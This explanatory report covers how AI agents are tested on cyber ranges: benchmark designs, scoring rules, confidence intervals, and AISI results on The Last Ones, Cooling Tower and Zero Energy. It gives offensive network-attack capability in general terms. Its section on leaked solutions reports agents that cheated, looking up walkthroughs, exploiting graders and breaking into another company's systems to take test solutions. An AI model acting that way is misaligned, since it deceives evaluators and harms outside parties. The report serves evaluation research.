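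*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this check matters. The system automatically builds networks from 239 small environments, each with one publicly known flaw. Language-model agents first attack each environment and record the access its flaw requires and the access it gives. The system then links flaws when one gives the access the next requires, so a flaw that only lets the attacker read files can't lead to one that requires running commands. Finally, an agent with instructions for each flaw tries to complete the whole path.

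In a sample of 200 networks, 190 started correctly, but the agent completed the path in only 120. Checking only that the machines were running would have accepted 70 networks without a proven path. Some rejected networks may still be solvable, since a second model completed 12 of 150 that the first could not.

A network can have a working attack path and still be unrealistic. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that ARCeR, another automatic generator, checks configuration and deployment but not whether the scenario is realistic. Jiang and colleagues tested only unbranched chains of known flaws.

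### AgentCyberRange and its toolchain

The fullest public example of this procedure is AgentCyberRange. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) released it with a set of tools called Cage, which is unrelated to the CAGE challenges on CybORG. Six security experts helped build the benchmark, which has two parts.

The first part tests break-ins through websites. It has 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, of which 56 were publicly known and 18 were previously undisclosed. The designers planted the other 36 behind ordinary features, so an agent has to explore the application to find them.

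The second part tests movement through a network. Its eight ranges contain 156 internal machines, with 15 to 23 in each. Only 43 are on the planned attack chains, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services, so the agent has to work out which are worth attacking. Some ranges restart machines during the run to test whether the agent can keep its access, and some include defences.

The machines are containers, which are isolated groups of programs that share the core of one operating system. Containers are quick to create and delete. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose full virtual machines instead because virtual machines isolate the agent more strongly.

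Cage has four main components:

- An adapter translates the task and step limit into the form that each agent's software expects. Adding a new agent requires a new adapter but no change to the ranges.
- An agent manager starts each trial in its own container. A relay between the agent and its language model records every request and reply in one format.
- A benchmark manager builds the targets, checks that they are ready, gives the agent the entry points and cleans up afterwards.
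- A verifier looks for evidence of success.

On the networks, the agent has to leave a marker file on each machine it captures. For tasks that require administrator rights, the file has to go in a folder only an administrator can write to. The verifier regularly checks every machine for these files.

The website verifier checks for the effect of the attack. If a flaw exposes the database, for example, the agent has to retrieve a random value stored there. The verifier also compares the location of the attack with the benchmark's list of known flaws, because an application may have several flaws of the same type. This makes the score more precise, but the agent gets no credit for valid flaws that are not on the list. GPT-5.5 found one such flaw, previously unreported, in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI-generated media. Liu and colleagues had to confirm such flaws by hand and did not include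 them in the score.

### How six agents scored

Liu and colleagues tested six models, running each in its developer's own coding agent where one existed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All six had the same attacking machine, standard security tools and short instructions for using them. They had up to 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, and two hours for either. Each agent attempted every task three times.

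The table gives results for agents that received only the website's address or the network's entry points. "Any of three" counts a flaw or machine if the agent succeeded on it in at least one of the three runs.

| Model and agent software | Web flaws: one run | Average of three | Any of three | Network machines: one run | Average of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 19.1% | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
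| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 16.4% | 14.5% | 26.4% | 12.2% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 10.9% | 12.4% | 20.9% | 19.5% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 10.0% | 8.2% | 18.2% | 9.8% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.8% | 8.2% | 15.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.6% | 3.0% | 8.2% | 12.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network percentages are shares of machines captured, so an agent could score well without finishing any range. In one range, GPT-5.5 got through three sections of the network but never found the login it needed for the last target. The percentages fit a total of 41 machines (13 of 41 is 31.7 percent), although the description of the ranges lists 43 on the attack chains.

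The two-hour time limit may have lowered some scores. GLM-5.1 spent an average of 111 minutes on each network, so many of its runs probably reached or came close to the limit. A faster connection to the same model might have produced a higher score.

Some hints raised scores much more than others. Telling GPT-5.5 which web addresses had flaws raised its average on the websites from 16.1 to 32.1 percent, but adding the type of each flaw raised it only to 33.0 percent. On the networks, a map barely helped, while details of specific weaknesses raised the average from 31.7 to 46.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern on their networks. The model Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 percent with only the entry address and objective, 20.1 percent with a map, and 55.7 percent when it was also given the known flaws and required passwords.

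### Where the agents failed

On the websites, agents mostly failed because they did not explore far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws two interactions from the starting page, but only 11 percent of those six interactions away.

On the networks, agents spent many steps on machines with no useful weakness. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of such distractions by adding background machines to otherwise identical networks. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, Kimi-K3's completion rate fell from 60.8 to 50.2 percent, and its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177.

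Agents also failed to use machines they had captured. In one AgentCyberRange network, the planned route used passwords in the company's internal wiki to reach its code repository. Agents took over the wiki but did not search it properly, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold for penetration testing, failed there too.

The same agent's results could also vary widely between runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made attack on a service and failed, but in another it wrote its own attack on that service and captured the machine.

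### CAIBench's smaller ranges

AgentCyberRange's networks are much larger than most of the ten ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. In one attempt at each CAIBench range, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 60 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1 on 50 percent, and alias0 on 30 percent. The company Alias Robotics developed both the benchmark and the two alias models, so it has an interest in how they compare with other models.

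CAIBench's scores are higher than AgentCyberRange's, but the tasks are quite different. All ten CAIBench ranges come from public collections, so the models may have seen published solutions in training. Two of the ten also appear in CAIBench's set of basic puzzles. GPT-5's score of 60 percent is little evidence that it could get through a large company network.

### Four ways to score a run

Evaluators commonly use four scoring rules:

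- A flag score counts the secret strings that the agent returns. The company network could have one on every machine or only one in the payroll file.
- A step score counts how far the agent got along a planned sequence of actions.
- A milestone score gives credit for chosen achievements, such as finding the stored password or controlling the account server.
- End-to-end completion gives credit only if the agent reaches the final objective in one run.

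Scoring rules can overlap. AgentCyberRange, for example, uses marker files to count each captured machine as a milestone. Agents learned from the prompt that capturing more machines usually earns more than gaining administrator rights on one, so the scoring rule may have influenced what they tried.

Partial credit is useful when few agents finish. In pilot runs by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, no agent obtained the final flag in any of the ten puzzles, so scoring only final flags would have ranked all agents equally. In the main test, partial credit for milestones produced scores from 5 percent for the weakest of ten models to 35 percent for the strongest. But the milestones came from published solutions, so they can miss progress along another valid route.

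Milestones are also harder to check automatically. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each log and another award the credit. They compared the models' scores with human ratings using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78, and the best pair of models reached 0.72 with the humans. But with one summarising model, agreement was below zero whichever model awarded the credit, probably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence. A marker file avoids this problem where the milestone leaves something a program can check.

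*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) combines an AI judge with records of behaviour, such as how often an agent retries a step or moves on too early. These records can help explain a low score, but an agent that retries often may simply be persistent.

The choice of scoring rule can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose two agents each attack the company network ten times, and the planted path has four machines. Agent A captures the first three every time but never opens the payroll file. Agent B fails at the web server in six runs and completes the path in the other four.

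| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the path completed | 75% | 40% | A |
| End-to-end completion | 0% | 40% | B |

Agent B is the greater threat to the payroll file, while Agent A is more reliable at the earlier stages. Readers can see this difference if the evaluator reports both scores.

The ranking in AgentCyberRange's network results similarly changes with how runs are combined. Qwen-3.7-Max ranks second and Claude Opus 4.7 ties for fourth on a single run, but Opus ranks second and Qwen third when three runs are averaged.

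How refusals are scored can also change how agents rank. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Opus declined to continue for safety reasons, while Jiang and colleagues counted refusals as failures. If an agent refused four of twelve runs and succeeded in four others, it would score 50 percent under the first rule and 33 percent under the second. The first score is a better estimate of what the model can do when it cooperates, while the second describes what a user would get from the model with its safeguards.

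According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in security, scores are comparable only if the settings match, including how refusals are treated.

### Why long chains are hard

The Last Ones, one of the UK AI Security Institute's ranges, has a 32-step attack chain. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 is p³². That is about 52 percent if p is 98 percent, and about 19 percent if p is 95 percent. To complete the chain in 90 percent of runs, the agent would need about 99.7 percent reliability at every step.

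Small improvements at each step can greatly increase how often an agent completes the whole chain. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95 to 98 percent completes the chain almost three times as often.

Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and an agent can often try again after a failure. Two independent attempts at each step would raise the agent's reliability per step from 95 to 99.75 percent, and its chance of completing the chain from 19 to about 92 percent, but retries leave less of the budget for later steps. If the agent can manage one of the steps only 20 percent of the time, it will complete the whole chain at most 20 percent of the time.

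A run that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. The networks of Jiang and colleagues have three flaws in sequence. Kimi-K3 reached the first objective in 73.8 percent of runs, the second in 64.2 percent and the third in 55.7 percent. About 87 percent of the runs that reached one objective went on to reach the next. If each stage had been an independent 73.8 percent chance, only about 40 percent of runs would have reached the third objective.

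One likely reason is that many of the runs in which the agent would have struggled later had already failed at the first flaw. The later flaws may also have been easier for it. Either way, multiplying an average success rate by itself would have underestimated this agent.

Based on the same figures, Kimi-K3 completed an average of (73.8 + 64.2 + 55.7) / 3, or 64.6 percent, of the path. This step score is higher than its end-to-end completion score of 55.7 percent.

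### What a few runs can show

Runs on large networks are slow and expensive, and results on the hardest ranges often come from about ten. A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a result is. For small numbers of runs, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the centre of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384, or about 36 percent. The margin on each side is about 25 percentage points.

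| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 0–56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22–40% |

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs has twice the observed success rate of one that succeeds in 3, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 76 percent.

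The formula assumes independent runs under the same conditions. AgentCyberRange's 41 machines are not 41 independent trials, because an agent that fails at the entrance to a network also misses every machine behind it. The change in rank between Opus and Qwen may therefore be mostly due to chance. GPT-5.5's lead is more convincing because the model comes first in all six columns of the table.

On CAIBench, GPT-5 scored 60 percent and alias0 scored 30 percent. These scores fit the 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 in the table, but they come from one attempt at each of ten different ranges. The designers chose those ranges by hand rather than at random, so the intervals don't describe how the agents would perform on similar ranges.

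### Leaked solutions and shortcuts

An agent can also get a high score without doing the work that the test is meant to measure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI at NIST, divides this cheating into solution contamination, where the agent gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In CAISI's own logs, some agents looked up walkthroughs of hacking puzzles online, and others crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it.

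Agents cheat often enough to affect results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a UK test used shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions on tasks with hidden flags. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14 percent of cases. In July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems and took test solutions from its database.

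Because the string on the company network is random, an agent cannot produce it from memory. The agent could still follow a memorised route, so the evaluator has to vary the route as well. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also removed known solutions from their agents' web searches, but they could not rule out that the models had seen some in training.

The verifier needs protection too. If the agent could reach the machine that stores the correct string, it could copy the string without touching the file server. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that scored 100 percent on six benchmarks by exploiting their software, without solving any tasks. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two fixes to the scoring and tasks of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, stopped agents from cheating and lowered their success rates.

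Some unplanned routes are legitimate. For example, an agent might guess the administrator's password and never need the one stored on the web server. A real attacker could do the same, so the run should count as a success, even though it no longer tests whether the agent can find and reuse a stored password. Copying the string from the verifier is cheating, because a real company has no verifier. Evaluators can check whether a shortcut would exist outside the test, and report successes by unplanned routes separately.

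### Finding problems in the logs

The run log often reveals a shortcut that the final score rarely shows. An agent that returns the payroll string without ever connecting to the file server must have obtained it some other way. Other warning signs are a web search for the name of the test, traffic to an address outside the range, or success in far fewer steps than usual.

Reading every log by hand takes too long for a large test. CAISI uses language models to check the logs against a list of known forms of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude. A separate label marks solutions that the designers did not intend. Because the models can misread logs, people still need to check a sample, including some runs that the models did not flag.

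Logs also help evaluators find broken ranges. If every agent fails at the account server with the same connection error, the server or a network rule may be at fault. Rerunning the scripted attack can confirm this. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,740 runs and removed 73 because the range had failed to start or broken down during the attack. They also removed 48 with incomplete records, but kept runs in which the agent had failed. Counting range failures as agent failures would have made the scores slightly too low.

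## How far have AI agents got on the hardest ranges?

The strongest AI agents can now take over a simulated company network that has modern protections and no planted path, as long as no security team responds. Most of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has built a series of increasingly hard ranges. At the start of 2026, no model had finished The Last Ones, a range with a planted path. By mid-November, two OpenAI models had solved the much harder Zero Energy in every run that reached its end.

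### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a range that reproduces an attack on a company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four subnets, with a planted attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must steal data from a protected internal database. Because the agent is already connected, the range does not test how an outsider would get into the network.

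The path includes reconnaissance, exploitation, theft of login details, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its original code). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which show roughly where an agent got stuck. The agent uses real attack tools in a virtualised environment, so the range is closer to an emulation than to a simulator such as CybORG, although AISI calls the network simulated.

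Cooling Tower reproduces an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but it remained unsolved for longer than The Last Ones. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to which of two ranges is harder.

The two ranges have no defenders and don't penalise agents for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI first published results for seven language models on these ranges in early 2026, and none of the models finished either one.

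### How the token budget changes the score

AISI allows an agent up to 100 million tokens for one run on a range, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows for each puzzle when it tracks progress over time. During the run, the scaffold condenses older parts of the record so that it fits in the model's context.

Whether an agent completes a range can depend on its token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens might therefore have concluded that no model could complete the range.

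The result also depends on whether the agent uses its tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. Suppose an agent needs 40 million tokens to reach the payroll file in the five-machine company network. One attempt with 100 million tokens could succeed, but four attempts with 25 million each would all end too early. Short attempts are more useful when an early step depends on luck, such as noticing the password stored on the web server, because an agent that misses it can start again.

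AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. It compared 78 of its own hacking puzzles with 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In both sets, the smallest number of tokens that any agent needed roughly followed a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

By this rule, a 20-hour task needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task of the same kind, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. But individual tasks vary considerably around the trend, and AISI has tested the rule only on hacking and software tasks.

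The budget also affects estimates of how fast agents are improving. AISI tracks each model's 80 percent time horizon, which is how long an expert takes on tasks that the model would complete 80 percent of the time.

| Budget per puzzle | Time horizon of one recent model | Time horizon of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 50 million tokens | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

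The 14-hour estimate is the least certain of these, because AISI's longest puzzle in May 2026 took an expert only 12 hours. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60 percent steeper with the larger token budget, which would shorten the doubling time by about 38 percent.

Extra tokens do not help with every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by trying an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, had already concluded that tests of recent models need large budgets.

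### The first completed attacks

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Three complete runs raise Mythos Preview's average. They account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average.

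OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range later that month. The Decoder reported 2 successes in 10 runs, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives 3 in 10. That post also covers a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
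| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten runs each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, as the confidence intervals in the previous section show. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

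GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had both got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT systems. They never reached the industrial controls, so their failures give almost no evidence of how well they could attack such equipment.

GPT-5.5's results also show that a network can be much harder than separate puzzles. The model solved five of AISI's six longest puzzles, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens per puzzle. On The Last Ones, it failed in 7 of 10 runs, even with up to 100 million tokens.

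AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

### Other models and ranges between May and December

Most of the leading results on AISI's ranges come from closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. AISI also tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

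These comparisons put GLM-5.2 just under seven months behind the closed models on the range, and four months behind on AISI's puzzles. AISI treats the range result as the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. An agent may also stall either because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long attack organised.

The open models were much cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if DeepSeek sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls.

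In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber ability.

Agents score lower on other groups' ranges, partly because those ranges limit each run. In AgentCyberRange's two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 captured under a third of the target machines. An agent that needed 30 million tokens to finish The Last Ones might not have had time to use that many in two hours. The networks also differ, so the two results do not conflict.

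Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as saying that it built a series of harder ranges after April, in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest was Zero Energy.

### How Zero Energy differs

Zero Energy reproduces the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and published the first results on December 1, 2026.

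Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones mainly in that nobody planted a path to the objective. If the five-machine company network had been designed this way, its designers would have secured all five machines as well as they could, without knowing how an attacker could reach the payroll file. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

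Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research sections. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts, and a forest is a self-contained set of them. An administrator in one forest has no automatic rights in another.

The network also has single sign-on, a special workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Endpoint protection software runs automatically, detecting and blocking malicious activity on individual machines.

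The agent starts on an attacking machine, with standard tools and no login details. It has to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section. This hash, a scrambled form of the password, would give the attacker control of the section's Windows machines. AISI told the agents the objective but gave them no hints.

Because the range has no planted path, AISI cannot score agents by counting the steps they complete, so an agent succeeds only if it supplies the correct hash. AISI also could not run a scripted attack beforehand to check that the range was solvable, so if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret.

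### Results on Zero Energy

AISI tested three OpenAI models. Two of them solved the range every time they were able to finish a run.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Counting that run as a failure would only lower the model's success rate to 92 percent. The perfect scores come from few runs, but the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be due to chance.

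GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40 percent as much. Its fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded and made the model look much less reliable.

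The agents' methods also differed from what AISI had seen on its earlier ranges. When the Astra models encountered a protected service, they formed a hypothesis, designed an experiment to test it and combined the result with what they had learned elsewhere. They also built or repaired their own tools. CybORG's abstract actions leave out this work, and Incalmo's ready-made programs did it for weaker models.

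AISI had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian* that the institute had thought the range would last much longer. AISI had already raised its forecasts several times during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

Infosecurity Magazine infers that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This may be true, but the comparison is indirect because Mythos Preview was tested on other ranges. The reported Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they can't show whether OpenAI was ahead of its competitors.

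### Where the test was easier than a real attack

AISI listed several conditions that limit what the results show. Most of them made the attack easier, but some may have made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI turned off the models' safeguards | Shows what the models can do, not what the public versions would agree to do |
| No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack | Easier |
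| Some Windows protections were off | Easier |
| The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Easier if the agents used flaws that later updates fixed |
| The agents needed only one administrator's password hash | Easier than an attack that also has to steal data or cause damage |
| The network had no real users or old, neglected systems | Probably harder, because both often give attackers a way in |
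| The network was small and had no cloud services | Either way |

The Windows protections were off because they rely on virtualization and did not work well on machines that were already virtual. One of them, Credential Guard, protects stored login details. The objective was to obtain such details, so its absence is one of the more important differences from a well-run company network. The agents might still have succeeded with it on by finding another route.

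Endpoint protection could still block some actions, but nobody investigated what it detected. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, which would give a real company's security team plenty of time to react if it noticed the attack.

AISI also thinks the scores could understate the models' abilities, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

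The agents had no internet access in any of the runs, and AISI monitored them to keep them inside the range. AISI's earlier cyber tests had routinely allowed internet access, and in one of them the agents acted against real people and organisations.

### What the router error changes

AISI had intended the agents to take over some outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected services inside. A mistake in a router's settings let them reach those services, and the servers that manage accounts, directly from their own machine at the start, though they still had no login details.

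On the company network, a similar error would let the attacker contact the account server from outside. The attacker would still have to break into that server, but would no longer need the web server or the administrator's workstation.

The error undermines any claim that the models can break into a hardened network from outside, because the results do not show how often they would have got past the outward-facing machines. An agent that always succeeded from inside but got past those machines only half the time would complete the whole attack in 50 percent of attempts. The published times and costs also leave out most of the work that getting past those machines would have required.

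The error also weakens the evidence that Zero Energy was hard to solve. The reviewers found no complete route in the design, but the agents attacked a network that was more open than the design. Nobody had reviewed that network for routes, because nobody had noticed the error.

The results are still good evidence of what the models can do once they are inside. Without a password, the Astra models got past the remaining protections and gained control of the research section. Security testers often deliberately start from inside, a set-up they call "assumed compromise", because real attackers may get in through a stolen password or a deceived employee. The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access, so the error makes the starting positions of the two ranges more alike.

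If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same error, the model also had the easier start and still never reached the objective, so the error would not explain why the Astra models did so much better.

Using the error was not cheating either, since real companies also misconfigure their routers. The agents' successes are real, but they achieved them on an easier network than AISI had meant to build.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The two positions would give separate scores for gaining access and for using it. After these changes, it will again be unclear whether the range can be solved, since the Astra models' success shows only that the version with the error can be.

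### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for deciding which abilities of its models need stronger safeguards. Critical is the level above High in its cybersecurity ratings. OpenAI says that a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- Without human help, the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them.
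- Given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026, it said that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical by the time AISI published the Zero Energy results, so the range can serve as an outside check on those ratings.

Zero Energy is most relevant to the second condition, but it does not support every part of that condition equally well.

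| Part of the condition | Evidence from Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Only a high-level goal | Strong: the agents received an objective and no hints |
| New strategies | Fairly strong: the agents ran experiments and built tools in ways AISI had not seen on earlier ranges |
| A complete attack | Weaker: the router error let the agents skip the intended first stage |
| A hardened target | Mixed: the network had many protections, but some were off and no security team responded |

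CursDeGuvernare reports that the agents' behavior supports OpenAI's rating. This is reasonable, especially because the range clearly separated the two models rated Critical from the one rated High. But results from a single range with an easier start than intended cannot establish whether the models meet the second condition. Much also depends on whether a "hardened" target must have people watching it, since Zero Energy did not include such a target.

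Zero Energy provides much less evidence about the first condition, because it is one artificial network and the condition concerns many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides more direct evidence. It reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. This is real progress towards the first condition, but several flaws are too few to show that the model could do the same across many hardened critical systems.

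Both kinds of test measure what a model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A refusal rate for individual requests does not show how often a determined attacker could complete a long attack. AISI's runs could not measure this either, because the safeguards were off.

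## What changes when the network is defended?

On a defended network, the defender can cut off access an attacker has already gained, so the attacker has to reach its objective before the defender finds it. In early tests, AI defenders lowered attackers' scores sharply on some networks and hardly at all on others. Some of the best results are hard to interpret because the defenders also made the network's own servers unreachable.

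### What a static range leaves out

In a static version of the five-machine company network, an attacker can try thousands of passwords on the web server and lose only time. On a defended network, the failed logins raise alerts. Someone may then block the attacker's address, disconnect the web server or change the stored password that opens the workstations. The attacker would then have to start again, against a defender who knows about the attack.

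A static range therefore gives an agent no reason to avoid detection. *StealthBench* (2026) points out that existing tests measure what attacking agents achieve but not how they achieve it. It proposes having a language model judge an agent's stealth from the full record of a run. Those judgments would still need checking against alerts from real monitoring tools.

The same limit applies to Zero Energy. After AISI published the results in December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

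### Four kinds of defence

"Defended" can mean several things, and they affect an attacker very differently.

| Defence | What happens after a suspicious action | What noise costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic endpoint protection | Software blocks the action on that machine | Usually one failed step, which the attacker can retry |
| Logged alerts without response | Monitoring tools record it | Nothing during the run, though evaluators can count the alerts later |
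| Live human team | People investigate, then isolate machines or change passwords | Possibly the whole attack, after a delay |
| AI defender | A program reads the alerts and responds | Possibly the whole attack, often after a shorter delay |

Zero Energy had endpoint protection but no security team. A human team is the most realistic opponent, but it is too expensive to hire for every new model. An AI defender can run overnight as often as the evaluator likes, although its decisions also vary between runs.

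### The design of Dynamic Cyber Ranges

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) is the fullest public comparison of defended and undefended networks. Researchers from Alias Robotics, the University of Naples and the range company CYBER RANGES ran one attacking agent on three kinds of infrastructure and added AI defenders on two of them.

The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in CAI, Alias Robotics' scaffold. It had a machine with standard tools and the address of an entry point, but no map of the target network or passwords for it. During long runs it sometimes stopped to wait for instructions, and a person told it to continue but gave no advice.

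The defender knew far more than the attacker. On the CYBER RANGES networks, it had the full network plan, administrators' passwords and access to the monitoring tools, and it started 30 minutes earlier. Real defenders also know their own networks, but they rarely get half an hour to prepare before an attack.

The easiest infrastructure was a pair of Hack The Box training labs, where the researchers could not install defenders. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a two-machine lab in 77 minutes. On a 15-machine lab, Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags. Another run captured 19, but the researchers rejected five of them because the agent had looked up published solutions.

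### Complete prevention on MHBench

The researchers next used eight networks from MHBench, the benchmark other researchers had used to test Incalmo. They added defenders to two of these networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, and gave the attacker an hour. They tried Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model, as defenders.

| Defence | Flags captured on the small network | Flags captured on the large network |
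|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender in control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A lone defender achieved little because the networks had several equivalent ways in. On the small network, it secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through the same flaw on the other. On the large network, protecting one of ten identical web servers left nine open.

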